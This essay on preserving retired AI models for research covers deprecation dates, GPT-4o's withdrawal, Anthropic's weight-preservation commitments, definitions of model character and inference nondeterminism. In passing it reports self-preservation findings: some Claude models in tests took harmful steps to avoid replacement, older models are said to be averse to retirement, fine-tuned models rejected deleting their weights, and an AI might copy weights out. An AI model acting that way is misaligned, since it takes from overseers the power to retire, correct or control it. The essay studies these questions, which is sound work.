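# Preserving AI models for research: what a faithful record of a model's character would need

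## What is model preservation, and why has it become a research question?

Model preservation is the practice of keeping an AI model, or a record of how it behaved, after its developer withdraws it from use. The models are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which take in text and produce text in reply. Many of the best-known ones run only on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. People use them through a chat application such as ChatGPT, or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests and receive answers. Once the developer ends both kinds of access, outsiders can no longer use the model. For recent models, this tends to happen between one and two and a half years after release.

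Losing a model matters to research because models differ in more than ability. Each has a character, a stable pattern in how it responds across many contexts, including its tone, values, interests and refusals. A successor can do better on every test and still answer quite differently. Anyone who wants to study the older model's character in ten years will depend on what somebody chose to keep, and there is no agreed method for choosing.

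### Where a model's character comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Running a model requires its weights and the right software.

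Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time so that it predicts the next token better. This yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further, using examples of good answers and ratings of competing ones. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), OpenAI uses ratings from people to produce a default "helpful assistant" that refuses harmful requests, while Anthropic adds ratings that a model generates using a set of written principles.

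Work by Milička and colleagues, linguists at Charles University in Prague, happens to show what post-training does. They gave each model the first 500 words of an existing text to continue. Base models did so without any instruction, but the post-trained chat models tended to analyse the passage, summarise it or answer questions about it until the researchers added a line telling them to continue. For one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they sampled both the base and post-trained versions, so readers can compare the two directly.

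A model's answers depend on its context as well as its weights. The context is everything the model receives before it answers: the conversation so far, any documents and tools, and usually a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer or the operator of an application puts ahead of the user's words. The Prague group tried to reproduce the original ChatGPT manner by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a leaked copy of ChatGPT's system prompt. When they put the instruction to continue a passage before the passage itself, they got about half the text they wanted and a high rate of refusals. Moving the instruction to the end of the passage fixed this.

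In the last step, sampling, the software randomly draws one token according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. If token i has the raw score z_i, the probability of drawing it is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. At T = 1 the model's computed probabilities are unchanged, and as T approaches 0 the software almost always picks the top-scoring token. At ordinary temperatures, a transcript is therefore only one sample of the model's possible responses, and a refusal in it might be what the model does nine times in ten or once in fifty.

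Milička and colleagues sampled their models at temperatures of both 0 and 1. Outsiders can no longer do that with recent Claude models. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's running list of withdrawals, the API rejects non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models, and the API version of 21 October 2026 removes the setting for every model.

Developers also revise a model without changing its name, so a careful record has to refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of the model. For example, the identifier claude-3-opus-20240229 includes the snapshot's date. A name like "GPT-4o" refers to several snapshots, and sometimes to versions that never had a date.

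### From release to retirement

Anthropic sorts its models into four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no further updates and may be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a retirement date. On that date, general access ends and requests to the model fail. The terms "deprecated" and "retired" don't indicate whether the model's weights are kept.

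Others use these words differently, which causes confusion. For its API, OpenAI distinguishes active, deprecated and shut-down models much as Anthropic does. But in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page for users, "deprecated" describes models on the day they disappeared from the application. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an independent essay, criticizes the same mismatch. A model's retirement date can also depend on how people access it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude models, sets its own dates, and OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

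The table below gives API dates as listed by Anthropic on 3 December 2026 and by OpenAI on 18 November 2026. It counts time from the date in each snapshot's identifier, which can be slightly earlier than the release date. For example, Claude 3 Opus is dated 29 February 2024 but came out on 4 March.

| Model | Snapshot date | Retirement announced | End of API access | Months from snapshot to end |
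|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 (due) | 15 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (due) | 29 |
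| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (due) | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (due) | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 16 |
| GPT-5 pro | 6 October 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 (due) | 17 |

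Inside ChatGPT the turnover is faster. GPT-5.1 left the application on 11 March 2026, less than four months after its snapshot date.

Once a developer announces a model's retirement, outsiders have only the notice period left in which to record it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, but it may give less notice when safety or compliance requires it. It has given the GPT-4o snapshots only three months, without stating a reason on its deprecation page. ChatGPT users have had less notice, with about two weeks for GPT-4o and, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

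Most people who depend on a model do not act within this window. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown date. Some of those projects were probably dormant, since annotators found an actual repair in only 40 per cent of a sample of the late changes. Ordinary use also leaves few records of retired models. Only 4.5 per cent of all the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, the kind of test that would have recorded the old model's behaviour before the switch.

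Model retirement also makes scientific results harder to reproduce. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42 per cent of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Of 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third appeared after its retirement, so nobody can rerun those experiments as published. The 42 per cent figure is now too low, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, the second most used model in their collection, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one.

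### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

Until August 2025, model retirement was mainly a nuisance for programmers. It became a public controversy with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the application.

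The outcry was large enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reversed the decision within days, though only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back (Futurism, *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation", and that they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. A developer was now giving a model's character, rather than its capability, as one reason to keep it running.

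The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because newer models had incorporated the feedback and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, according to the company. If that percentage is of all ChatGPT users, it includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, and so understates how many people wanted it. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept the model inside their custom assistants until 3 April, and the dated API snapshots are due to remain available until January 2027.

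There were also arguments against keeping GPT-4o available. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and by early 2026 several lawsuits centred on the model, some alleging wrongful death. A developer can have good reasons to end access to a model even when researchers have equally good reasons to study it.

GPT-4o's final months are difficult to reconstruct. Wu reports that in March 2025 OpenAI offered developers the version then running in ChatGPT, under the undated name chatgpt-4o-latest, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 and, by August, had not issued a dated snapshot of that later version. The newest GPT-4o snapshot is from November 2024, so it predates the model that the protesters were defending. From September 2025, ChatGPT could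 also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A chat saved under the name GPT-4o that autumn may therefore include replies from a different model.

### What developers have promised to keep

In Kim's comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models. Under its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), the company will keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models that see significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as it exists. It will also write a post-deployment report on each model it deprecates. For the report, staff will interview the model about its development, use and deployment, note any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts with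 their own analysis. Anthropic had already tried this process on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it.

Anthropic gives four reasons. The first is safety. In tests, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful steps to avoid it, and the company hopes that a gentler form of retirement will make this less likely. The second is that users who value a particular model lose it when it is retired. Third, retirement restricts research on past models, especially comparisons with newer ones. Fourth, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, though Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative. Only the research reason bears directly on what a later scholar would need. Weights and an interview serve all four purposes to some degree, but nobody designed them as a research archive.

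Anthropic's November commitments have limits. The company does not promise to act on the preferences it records or to keep models available. It retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with their number, and it says it is exploring public access after retirement. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after January 2026, but in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* it declined to commit to the same for every model. The November document promises to preserve the post-deployment reports but not to publish them. It names no outside body that would take the weights if the company closed, and it does not mention system prompts, the software that runs the weights, or samples of ordinary use.

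Still, the commitments went further than anything the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, had seen from other AI companies. OpenAI's deprecation page covers notice periods, replacements and shutdown dates but has no statement on weights. OpenAI does offer dedicated capacity after shutdown, which implies that it keeps some weights for a while, but this is a service for paying customers, not a preservation policy. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown dates for its Gemini models, and Kim's summary of its policy includes nothing on weights either. Without a promise from either company, outsiders cannot count on the weights being available, though the lack of one is no evidence that either company deletes them.

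Google's practice of redirecting requests raises a separate difficulty. TecAdmin (2026), a technical site that collected the providers' dates in November, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash as models whose requests go automatically to newer models from 1 December 2026. Software that requests an old model by name then gets an answer from a newer one, without an error message to show researchers that the old model is gone.

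Open-weight models are much easier to preserve. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights of certain models, so copies exist outside the developer's control. Milička and colleagues therefore focus mostly on closed models, which they can sample only while the API is available.

### Who works on the question

The Prague linguists come closest to running an archive of model behaviour. Since spring 2024 they have collected continuations from 13 leading models, using 500 English texts and 676 Czech texts as prompts. The English collection holds about 27 million tokens and the Czech about 21.5 million. They keep the complete API responses, including token probabilities where a provider reveals them. The collection began as data for a small study of style, and they now describe it as an archive for models that disappear or change. They were too late to include the first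 GPT-3 model, davinci-001, which they call "probably lost forever", though OpenAI may still have the weights.

The founders of Anima Labs, a small research group, publish as Antra Tessera and Janus. In *On Deprecations* (2025), they argue that withdrawing models, which they call "deprecation", is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options while much remains uncertain. Fiora Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay written on the group's behalf that its founders did not review, adds the claim that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. Even a very good record would not answer the group's objection, because the group wants the models to stay in use.

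Users have organised as well. Wu gathered 61,846 posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. People's reasons included what they had built up with the model over long use and their judgement that the replacements were no substitute. Because a hashtag attracts supporters, the posts show what campaigners valued but not how many users agreed with them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked likely to be retired, a petition circulated on a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, according to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*. Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026.

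Some users try to preserve a model's character themselves. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) describes a user who taught others to "capture" a companion's character from GPT-4o and carry it over to Claude. She recommended Opus 4.5, which is now due to retire in January.

Efforts to preserve AI models began in companies, a linguistics department, a small laboratory and online forums, rather than among librarians and archivists, who have the longest experience of keeping digital objects usable after their makers lose interest. The literature is small and very new. vale.rocks' essay cites a 2024 proposal by Johnson and Obradovich for new ways of withdrawing models as the only notable earlier discussion its author could find, and the studies by Kim, Wu and Wolfrath's group all date from August or September 2026. Each project has devised its own procedure.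 Anthropic has a standard protocol for its interviews, and the linguists have a sampling scheme. Wolfrath and colleagues ask journals to require exact version names and, where long-term reproducibility matters, to have open weights archived alongside the paper.

A common standard would be hard to write while people have such different motives for preserving models. A biomedical researcher needs the exact snapshot and settings behind a published result, and has little interest in how the model converses. The #keep4o campaigners cared most about how the model conversed, and 500-word prompts from a reference corpus would capture little of that. Anthropic's interviews record what a model says about its own retirement, which interests people who worry about its welfare but is probably of little use to a linguist.

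## What exactly would an archive of a model's character preserve?

An archive of a model could aim to preserve at least five different things, and it can save one of them while losing another.

### Five candidate objects

The weights are the easiest part to define. They are a set of files in which every number has one correct value, and an exact copy is as good as the original. An archivist can use a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, to confirm that a copy is exact. The weights are lost once nobody has a readable copy. Further training produces a different set of weights, even if users notice no change.

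People who use ChatGPT or the Claude application interact with a configuration, which combines the model's weights with a system prompt, tools such as web search, and often stored notes about earlier conversations. A configuration can disappear while the model is still in service. When a developer rewrites the system prompt, the old configuration ends, and nobody can restore it unless someone saved the old prompt.

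The pattern that makes up a model's character comes from its weights and configuration, but keeping both does not guarantee that anyone can study the character. The weights might survive after people have lost the means to run them or forgotten the kinds of conversation in which the character showed. The character is lost when people can no longer find out how the model tended to respond, either by running it or by reading records.

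A conversation's text is lost when the last transcript disappears, but the conversation can no longer continue once the model that took part becomes unavailable, even if a transcript survives. The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain why in *Where is the Mind?*. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation and uses them to compute the next one. If the conversation moves to another server, the provider usually runs the transcript through the same weights to rebuild almost identical results, but a different model builds different internal states from the same text.

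When Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it", researchers found that it was already representing the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. Another model that took over after the first two words of the second line would have those words but not the plan, and might end on "habit" instead. An archive meant to let people resume old conversations therefore needs both the transcripts and the original weights.

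The last candidate is what people built around the model, including long working relationships, prompts they shared, and forums with their own vocabulary. This community ends when the people disperse or the model is no longer available, and an archive can preserve only evidence of it.

### A working definition of character

No standard definition of a model's character exists, but the way language models work suggests a usable one. Take a snapshot with fixed sampling settings. For every context c, it fixes a probability P(y | c) for every possible output y. If y consists of the tokens y_1 to y_n, this probability is the product of the next-token probabilities:

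P(y | c) = P(y_1 | c) × P(y_2 | c, y_1) × ... × P(y_n | c, y_1, ..., y_{n−1})

The snapshot is like a table with a row for every context. The table is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different contexts of just 20 tokens. The weights are valuable to an archive because anyone who can run them can produce any row they need.

Character is a summary of part of the table. Let f be a measure that gives each reply a number, such as 1 if the reply declines a request and 0 if it does not. The model's average on this measure in context c is

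t(c) = the sum, over all outputs y, of P(y | c) × f(c, y)

The definition then needs a range of contexts C and a tolerance ε. The model has a trait over C if t(c) varies by no more than ε across nearly all of C. Its character over C is the set of its traits and their levels. C can be as narrow as requests for medical advice in Czech, so the definition also covers habits that appear only in some situations.

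A collection of transcripts covers a finite number of contexts, with one or more outputs sampled from the model's distribution for each. It contains no direct evidence about contexts that nobody tried, and its evidence about the others is uncertain. If a model replies to the same prompt 100 times without refusing, its true refusal rate could still be almost 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

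An invented example shows why the definition has to include the range. A museum and a law library use the same snapshot. The museum's system prompt specifies a cheerful family guide who keeps answers short and ends them with a question. The library's specifies a formal research assistant who avoids small talk. Visitors to each ask whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. The museum's guide calls it a great historical whodunnit, mentions that many of the accounts blaming Richard were written under the dynasty that overthrew him, and asks the children whom they suspect. The library's assistant gives only the same warning about the sources, in two dry sentences.

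Suppose someone asks both deployments 200 history questions, many times each. For every question, about 80 per cent of the museum's replies contain a joke, against 1 per cent of the library's. Warnings about doubtful evidence appear in about 91 per cent of the museum's replies and 94 per cent of the library's. A historian with only one deployment's logs would describe that deployment correctly, but would call the model playful if the logs were the museum's and dour if they were the library's. If the stated range includes both deployments and ε is 5 percentage points, caution about evidence is part of the model's character and joking is not.

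Whether real models have much character across a wide range of contexts is an empirical question. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. Four directions of variation accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles in Google's Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the largest direction ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to fantastical ones such as demon. This suggests that a model's many apparent characters have a fairly simple structure, though the evidence comes from one study of smaller models.

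In the same work, a long exchange that kept asking Qwen about its own experience moved the model steadily away from the assistant end, until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then altered the stored intermediate results of such a conversation, shifting the model's own earlier turns back towards the assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one always called itself a language model. They call these results preliminary, but if they hold up, an archive built from short, separate prompts would capture the default assistant and miss characters that appear only after hours of talk. Those may be the characters that attached users knew best.

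### Faithful for what purpose?

Archivists have worked on a similar problem since the late 1990s, when the CEDARS digital preservation project introduced the idea of significant properties. Knight (2009) explains in *InSPECT Framework Report* that cost and changing technology often make it impractical to reproduce every aspect of a digital object. Curators therefore have to decide which characteristics must survive for people to keep using the object, understanding it, and accepting it as evidence of what it purports to record. Knight's project concluded that no single list of properties would be enough, because an object's creator and its later users need different things from it. According to *A literature review* (2011), many people in the field think they cannot know what to preserve until they have defined these properties.

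Knight also uses a framework from the National Archives of Australia that distinguishes a source, a process and a performance. In a play, the script is the source, the actor's work is the process, and the audience sees the performance. A different actor gives a different performance of the same script. For a language model, the weights are the source; the software, hardware and context make up the process; and the reply, which is all that users see, is the performance.

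*Principles for Digital Preservation* sets a strict standard for how close a later performance must be to the original. A repeat R of an earlier performance P is authentic if it is a faithful copy except for a shift in time, so that R(t) = P(t − t_start). This works for a sound recording, but a language model sampled at an ordinary temperature would fail this test even when compared with itself, because it can answer the same prompt differently a minute later.

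The more useful standard for models comes from *A Framework for Software Preservation* (Matthews, Shaon and colleagues, 2010). The paper calls preserved software adequate if it keeps a chosen set of significant properties "to an acceptable tolerance". In its example, an emulated version of the 1990s game *Prince of Persia*, some operations fail and part of the original look is gone, but people can still play the whole game. The paper separates adequacy from authenticity, which it treats as a matter of trust, based on whether users can trace where the software came from and check that nobody has altered it.

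An archived model could be authentic or adequate without being both. Authentic weights might perform inadequately on new software. A newer model trained to imitate an old one might be adequate for some studies, but nobody should catalogue it as the original.

In the notation above, a record is faithful for a purpose if, on every measure that matters to that purpose and across the contexts that matter, its t(c) is close enough to the original's. Suppose engineers rebuild a retired model. It refuses requests at rates within one percentage point of the original, but its sentences average 14 words instead of 19. For a study of refusals, the reconstruction is faithful. For a study of prose style it isn't, and there is no further fact about whether it is faithful overall. Some other purposes would lead to different choices:

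| Purpose | What has to survive | What an archive could let go |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a biomedical experiment | The snapshot, settings and prompts, with scores inside the original run-to-run variation | Conversational manner |
| Comparing prose style between models | Word choice and sentence structure across many kinds of text | Tools, factual accuracy |
| Studying refusals | How often and in what words the model declines, under several system prompts | Speed, page layout |
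| Understanding users' attachment | Long conversations with both sides included, and any stored memory | Benchmark scores |

Matthews and colleagues recommend testing adequacy against cases with known results. For a model, somebody has to record those results while the original still runs.

### What are people talking to?

Philosophers disagree about which of the five objects, if any, people talk to. Chalmers gives the best-known answer in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people interact with quasi-agents, which have something like beliefs and desires, and that these are virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation. According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers starts from hundreds of emails from people who had talked with a language model over a long period. Many of them believed that a conscious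 being had emerged.

Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's reasons for not identifying the conversational entity with the model or the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change as a conversation proceeds, and its behaviour varies too much across contexts to fit one set of beliefs. The hardware may change between replies, with one coming from a machine in New York and the next from Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. Chalmers compares the conversational entity to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which is still one cart even though computers around the world maintain it.

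If Chalmers is right, the natural unit for an archive is the conversation with its memory. The archive would also have to record which model wrote each reply, since a thread can pass from one model to another, as ChatGPT conversations sometimes did from September 2025. But his view fits poorly with what users say they lose. On his view, users whose old chats now open in a newer model are still talking to the same thing, because the thread continues. Many #keep4o campaigners thought the successors were no substitute, so they were missing something closer to character.

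Beckmann and Butlin partly agree with the campaigners, since they think that changing models mid-conversation probably brings in a new mind. They also describe a view on which a mind consists of the mechanisms at work in a model whenever a particular persona is active, so the same mind would appear in many separate conversations. Of the positions in this debate, this one is closest to character as defined above. An archive based on it would need both the weights and contexts that bring out the persona. They consider this view a serious candidate, along with two others, and do not choose among the three.

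The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation, and calls the impression that something does a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that a character is real if its behaviour shows patterns that let people predict it accurately, robustly and without too much effort. It distinguishes the character from the underlying model that simulates it. Archivists do not have to settle this dispute, because Birch could accept that the patterns exist and still deny that there is a persisting interlocutor. But the paper also treats the character as something that develops while user and model adjust to each other, so an archive that keeps only the model's half of a conversation loses some of the evidence.

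*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that a model's answer to what would count as losing it depends heavily on training. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open-weight models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the weights, the running process or the model family. The training texts expressed no preferences. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete every copy of those weights. When the plan was to shut down one deployment and delete its parameters, the same models approved in 74 per cent of decisions if an identical deployment would take over, and in 18 per cent if an unrelated one would. Before the training, under 1 per cent of the models' answers had accepted an identical deployment as the model itself. An archivist can record such answers as part of a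 model's character, but cannot use them to determine what the archive ought to contain.

### Severed ties and dormant models

Tessera and Janus of Anima Labs assume that developers will keep a retired model's weights, but still object to retirement. In their view, stored weights preserve a model's substrate but not its ties to the world. They argue that a released model becomes part of ongoing conversations, working habits and communities, which dissolve or reorganise around other models once access ends. If someone restarted the model years later, its weights would be identical, but it would be a newcomer because other models would have taken its place. They also reject the idea that a successor carries the model on, because models change a lot between generations and the new one doesn't inherit the old one's relationships.

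An obvious reply is that retiring a model is closer to suspending a service than to destroying something, because the developer can load the stored weights again. Tessera and Janus answer that if nobody ever does, the model has in practice been permanently withdrawn.

The two sides are mostly discussing different things. The dormancy reply is right about character because conversations do not change the weights in current systems, so a model stored for ten years will have the same distribution over outputs, provided that somebody can still run it. The reply is also right about a single conversation if the transcript and any memory files survive. It is wrong about relationships, because they depend partly on the people, who will have changed.

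An archive can't repair that loss, but it can document the ties while they exist by collecting conversations that users agree to donate, the prompts and memory files that communities shared, and interviews with the people involved. An archive with limited time should start with this material from users, because it scatters quickly after a model is retired, while weights in secure storage can be archived later.

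Archives routinely hold papers that nobody may read for decades, and historians still count them as preserved. But such collections usually have an opening date and a custodian who is independent of the author. Anthropic's commitment to keep its weights has neither. Until researchers can access a stored model, they cannot use it to answer their questions.

Another argument from Tessera and Janus favours storing weights. They compare a withdrawn model to an author whom nobody can ask anything new. Transcripts keep what the model wrote, but only the working model can show how it would have answered a question nobody had thought to ask. They add that a model's knowledge stops at a particular date, so a model trained before an idea was published can discuss the problem it solves without knowing the answer, which a later model cannot do.

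### Doubts about stored weights

The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights as a precedent, but doubts that it would help a model survive, if a model can survive at all. Its central comparison is with DNA. If someone kept your DNA and used it after your death to create people with your genes, you would not expect to wake up as one of them. Weights, unlike DNA, encode a psychology, but the essay argues that an exact double of you in a distant galaxy, with your psychology as well as your genes, would not make you survive either.

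The individual may be the particular hardware on which the model ran. In that case, keeping one copy of the weights would preserve very little, and keeping all the machines would cost too much. The essay's rough estimates, which came from three chatbots, are under $100 a year to store one copy and at least a million times as much to keep all the hardware.

Even if all of this is correct, it does little to weaken the case for a research archive. The argument is about whether a particular individual survives, but a historian of AI only needs a system that responds in the same way, and a duplicate does that as well as the original. The DNA comparison also fails in the respect that matters most to her, because a clone would grow up with different memories and opinions, while a copy of the weights, given the same context, has the same distribution over outputs.

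Anything a model picks up during a conversation is stored outside its weights, in temporary results or separate memory files. The essay treats this information as a small part of a model's psychology, but it matters more for research than for survival. Someone studying a companion that a user shaped over many months would need it as a main source.

The essay also reports an objection from Olle Häggström. He argues that if a developer discovers that a deployed model has extremely dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons, the developer should not honour a promise to keep the weights, because somebody might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. The essay describes this argument as fairly compelling and favours a commitment with safety exceptions. A developer who used such an exception might have to delete the weights within days, and later researchers would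 then have only the transcripts and measurements already collected.

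## Is it enough to keep the weights?

Weights need other software to produce a reply, and a deployed model also has instructions, filters and tools that shape what users see. Someone who kept only the weights might be unable to run the model, or might get it running without noticing that it no longer answers like the model people knew.

### What has to survive with the weights

| Component | What it does | What would change without it |
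|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Specifies the calculations that use the weights | Nothing runs, or a wrong setting garbles long texts while short ones look normal |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens and back | The model receives scrambled text and returns gibberish |
| Chat template | Marks where the system prompt and each speaker's turn begin and end | The model may continue the user's message or write both sides of the conversation |
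| Default system prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Tone, length and some refusals change |
| Sampling settings | Control the random choice of each token | Replies become more uniform or more erratic |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the calculations keep | Single replies differ, and very coarse rounding may change behaviour in general |
| Safety filters | Block or redirect some messages before or after the model handles them | The model answers requests that the public service turned away |
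| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or read stored notes | The model answers from memory, or tries to use something that isn't there |
| Hardware, or an emulation of it | Carries out the calculations | Nothing runs, or small numerical differences appear |

Restorers could find some missing details by trial and error. One example is the number of attention heads, the parallel units a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. The weight files don't always show how many there are, since a row of 4,096 numbers could belong to 32 heads of 128 or 64 heads of 64. A restorer could try both, because only the right count would produce sensible text.

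Trial and error fails when wrong guesses also produce sensible text, as they do with almost any system prompt and a wide range of temperatures. Suppose a model originally ran at T = 1 and opened with a joke 10 per cent of the time and with a plain answer otherwise. At T = 0.5 the software in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the chance of a joke falls to 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2 per cent. A restorer who wrongly guessed 0.5 would see about an eighth as many jokes and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

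Safety filters that run as separate software are just as hard to infer, because they leave no trace in the weights. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly described switching sensitive GPT-4o conversations to another model as a safety mechanism, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A historian who ran GPT-4o's weights without knowing about the switching would see replies to distressed users that many of those users never received.

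Even a software time limit can affect how a model appears to behave. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audit their own study, which had reported a failure across whole families of models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. They realised that the models might still have been reasoning when the study's software timed out. They couldn't check by reproducing the failure, because the provider had retired the models. Ten of the study's fifteen models became unavailable between 11 June 2026, when the measurements ended, and the audit on 17 August. To limit such losses, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that publication venues require authors to archive their prompt templates, inference settings and sample logs.

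### Why the same weights and prompt can give different replies

If an archive kept everything in the table, rounding would still often cause the model to give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

Computers store fractions in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from an AI company, uses the example of a three-digit format, in which 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 because the remaining 3.4 doesn't fit. Rounding can happen at every addition, so the order affects the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

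This can affect language models because generating each token takes an enormous number of additions, often at low precision. BF16, a common format, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, while the more precise FP32 keeps 23.

Researchers disagree about why the order changes from one run to the next. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to how a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and rejects it. Its engineers repeated one multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. They attribute the changes to the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. When the batch is large, each GPU core can do whole sums by itself. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum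 across several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though not on what the other users wrote. Yuan and colleagues' measurements also fit this account, since batch size was one of the settings they varied.

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Under a different setup, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so the software picked it. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two replies diverge. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's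 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Sometimes the effect is much larger. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems in BF16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, accuracy varied by less than 2 points and answer length by about 200 tokens. Reasoning models write much longer texts with more near-ties, so their outputs have more chances to diverge. In FP32, the variation on these problems disappeared for all four models.

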